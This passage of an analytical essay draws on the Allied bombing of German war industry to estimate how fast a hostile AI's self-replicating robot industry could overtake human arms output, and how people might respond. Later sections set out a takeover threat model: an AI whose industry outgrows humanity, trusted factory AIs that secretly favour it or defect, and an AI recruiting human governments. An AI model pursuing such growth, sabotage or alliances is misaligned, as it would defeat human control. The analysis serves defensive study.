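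German arms output stalled for the first time in 1943. The chapter "Disintegration" in Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) finds no sustained progress between July 1943 and February 1944. British bombers had spent the spring attacking the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel. An article on HistoryNet says the attacks caused a steel shortfall of 400,000 tons a month and describes a shortage of components that spread through the economy. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) drew on captured records and interviews with German officials. It judged the raids less effective, finding that Ruhr steel output fell by about 10% and that air-raid alerts reduced production more than the damage did. Bomber Command did not keep up the attacks on the Ruhr, turning instead to Hamburg and then Berlin.

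From February to July 1944 the index jumped from 230 to 330, a pace at which output would double in under ten months. Tooze attributes two-thirds of the increase to aircraft, even though the Allies had attacked every known German aircraft plant in late February and the weeks that followed. The index exaggerated growth, and Speer padded the July figures further in a speech by adding output expected in the first week of August. But the rise in aircraft production was real, and it had several causes:

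- Bombs wrecked buildings much more often than the machine tools inside them.
- Aircraft factories had a lot of spare capacity, and a new emergency staff split production into small units that were hard to hit.
- Aircraft makers got steel, workers and transport that had previously gone to other weapons, including tanks.
- The working week rose to 72 hours, and the industry used tens of thousands of concentration camp prisoners, many of whom died.

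The most famous failure was the attack on ball bearings. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. After an American raid in August 1943, output there fell to 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and did not return for four months. German manufacturers used up their stocks, redesigned equipment to take other bearings and moved production elsewhere. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids measurably affected essential war production.

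Synthetic oil plants were much harder to replace or disperse. Their output fell from 310,000 tons a month before the attacks began in May 1944 to 17,000 in September. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. After a second raid, it was back to 75% of capacity in early July. The Allies attacked it 22 times, with over 6,500 bomber flights, to hold it to an average of 9% of capacity for the rest of the war. An automated industry held to 9% of its capacity would double every five and a half years instead of every six months, even if it never permanently lost a machine.

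Attacks on railways and canals caused the final collapse of German war production. German industry ran on coal that moved by rail and water, as Mierzejewski describes in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* (2007). The railways loaded about 900,000 wagons a week in August 1944 and 214,000 in early March 1945. Harrison and Voth report that the heavily bombed railway districts account for the whole decline in traffic in 1944. Arms output fell a month or two after wagon loadings did. Dispersal had made this worse, since scattered factories had to send parts to one another by train.

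### How much of this applies to robot factories

Destroying factories and machines had surprisingly little effect. Harrison and Voth cite an estimate that bombing destroyed a sixth of the industrial buildings and machines in what became the British and American zones of Germany. Spread over the two years from April 1943, that is about 0.8% a month. If the robot industry in the standard example suffered losses at that rate, it would still double every 6.4 months, and the crossover would come only four months later.

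The Allies did more harm by forcing Germany to defend itself and by cutting the links between factories. Germany built 93,000 military aircraft after 1941, and more than half were fighters. Speer recalled that in 1944 air defence took between a fifth and a half of several kinds of output, including heavy ammunition and electronics. An automated industry that had to divert resources on that scale would grow much more slowly, whether or not the raids hit anything.

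Germany could also protect its arms output for years by cutting civilian consumption, which by 1943 was about a fifth below its 1939 level. An automated industry has no civilian consumption to cut. To maintain weapons output while under attack, it would have to build fewer factories, so damage would slow its growth immediately.

Electricity might be the robot industry's weakest point, because its robot workers would need power as well as its machines. The Allies never attacked the German grid systematically because they believed that power from one region could make up for losses in another. The Survey concluded that they were wrong. Destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40% of Germany's generating capacity, and destroying 95 would have removed more than half.

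The Allies needed almost five years from the outbreak of war to build up the bombing that broke German production, and the industry in the standard example catches up in about the same time. But the Allies started with few heavy bombers, and only about 20% of the bombs they aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the target. Guided missiles would be far more accurate. The Allies also built only 3.7 times as many combat aircraft as Germany in 1944, whereas the human side in the standard example starts with a hundred times the industry's arms output.

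People could slow the industry by refusing to sell it chips, fuel or machine tools, but only until it could make its own.

### AI-directed workers on the human side

Either side could get the tenfold gain from AI-directed labour that Davidson and Hadshar estimate in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. They base the estimate mainly on how much the productivity of workers and firms varies today. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.

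If the human side got this gain on top of a tenfold surge, its output would rise a hundredfold. The automated industry would need another 3.3 doublings to catch up, and the crossover in the standard example would move from 59.8 months to 79.7. If the industry also had human workers and got the same gain, the two gains would cancel out.

A further tenfold gain is probably too generous. It includes a factor of 2 for office workers who move to manual jobs, but the wartime surge already counts them. Without that factor, the gain is sixfold and adds about 15 months. The factor of 3 for better-run firms is also doubtful. Binder's estimate, which compares factories that use the same inputs, implies that AI management would raise the average factory's output by only about 17%. Combined with a doubling in output per worker, this adds seven months, though a machinist who works twice as fast also needs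 twice as much steel.

People would also need AI they could trust in every factory. A system that secretly favoured the automated industry could misroute parts or reveal where the weapons were. Older, weaker systems might be safer, but they would probably manage production less well.

### When human industry doubles too

A better answer to a self-replicating industry might be another one. Suppose human output doubles every H months and there is no surge. The climb formula then applies throughout, with 1/H in place of log2(M)/T:

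crossover time = log2(1/s) / (1/D − 1/H)

If H is no longer than D, the hostile industry never catches up. The table uses a hostile industry that starts at 1% and doubles every six months. In the last column, the human side also completes a tenfold surge.

| Human doubling time (H) | Crossover, no surge | Crossover, tenfold surge |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays flat | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 24 months | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
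| 12 months | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 9 months | 10.0 years | 15 years |
| 7 months | 23 years | 35 years |
| 6 months or less | never | never |

Doubling production every year helps the human side more than a tenfold surge, and unlike the surge, it can continue after the supply of workers runs out.

The formula assumes that all of human industry doubles every H months from the start. In practice, people would have to start with a small robot industry of their own, and starting late could make it almost useless. Suppose people have completed a tenfold surge and also start a robot industry at 1% of pre-war arms output, a year after the hostile industry was that size. Both robot industries double every six months, so the human one is always a quarter as large. The human industry delays the crossover only from 59.8 months to 62.3.

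If people instead started their own robot industry at 4%, they would match the hostile industry from the first day and never fall behind. That is a small investment for a side that owns nearly all the world's factories. If arms take 4% of human industry, the investment is less than 0.2% of the total. Finding an AI to run the robots would be harder. If that AI later sided with the enemy, the hostile industry would immediately double in size.

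### Whether the largest economy pulls away

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson argues that if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy also grows fastest, and its lead widens. If two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its size, the smaller will have grown 2.5-fold by the time the larger has grown tenfold. The larger will then have 86% of the total, and 98% once it has grown a hundredfold.

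Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others alone. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise a country's share that far. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable gain relative to everyone else would raise the US share to about 70%.

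No country makes everything it needs, so suddenly breaking off trade would reduce output. Davidson imagines that it might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that expected to double its output every year might accept that loss, or might separate gradually so that its output never fell.

Davidson is least sure about copying. Countries that are behind can adopt others' inventions, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. To prevent it, the leader would have to stop spies and hackers, and keep its own companies from selling robots that foreigners could take apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to serve manufacturers in countries such as Germany. The first self-replicating robots might therefore be built largely abroad and go on multiplying there. Davidson thinks a serious effort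 to stop the spread would most likely come from the United States and its allies, which could extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

### When the rival is an AI

Davidson's argument about size favours people only if they can automate too, because it compares economies that have access to the same technology. A hostile AI's industry would start with a tiny share of world output, but if people have no self-replicating factories, it would be the largest industry of its kind even at 1% of human arms output.

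If the AI traded with people before a conflict, many of its factories would be in countries that people still govern, where they would be easier to seize than a secret base. But human manufacturers could also come to depend on the AI's advice. If the conflict then cut human output to a third and left the AI's industry unharmed, the crossover in the standard example would come nine and a half months sooner.

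Copying the industry's technology would probably be harder than copying another state's. Technology leaks out of a country partly because its companies compete for foreign customers, and an AI acting alone wouldn't leak technology that way. People could still capture robots and study how they were built, but they would need an AI to operate the copies, and the hostile system would not help. If people had a trustworthy AI of similar ability, they could bring their own doubling time close to the industry's. Without one, they would still need human workers to run the machines.

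The AI might also look for human allies. Davidson considers 100 equal economies, 51 of which band together and outgrow the other 49. Nothing would then stop 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresaw this might refuse to join. A government considering whether to help an AI outgrow its neighbours would have the same reason to refuse. But Davidson points out that people join coups despite similar risks, and a government that expected to lose anyway might help the AI.
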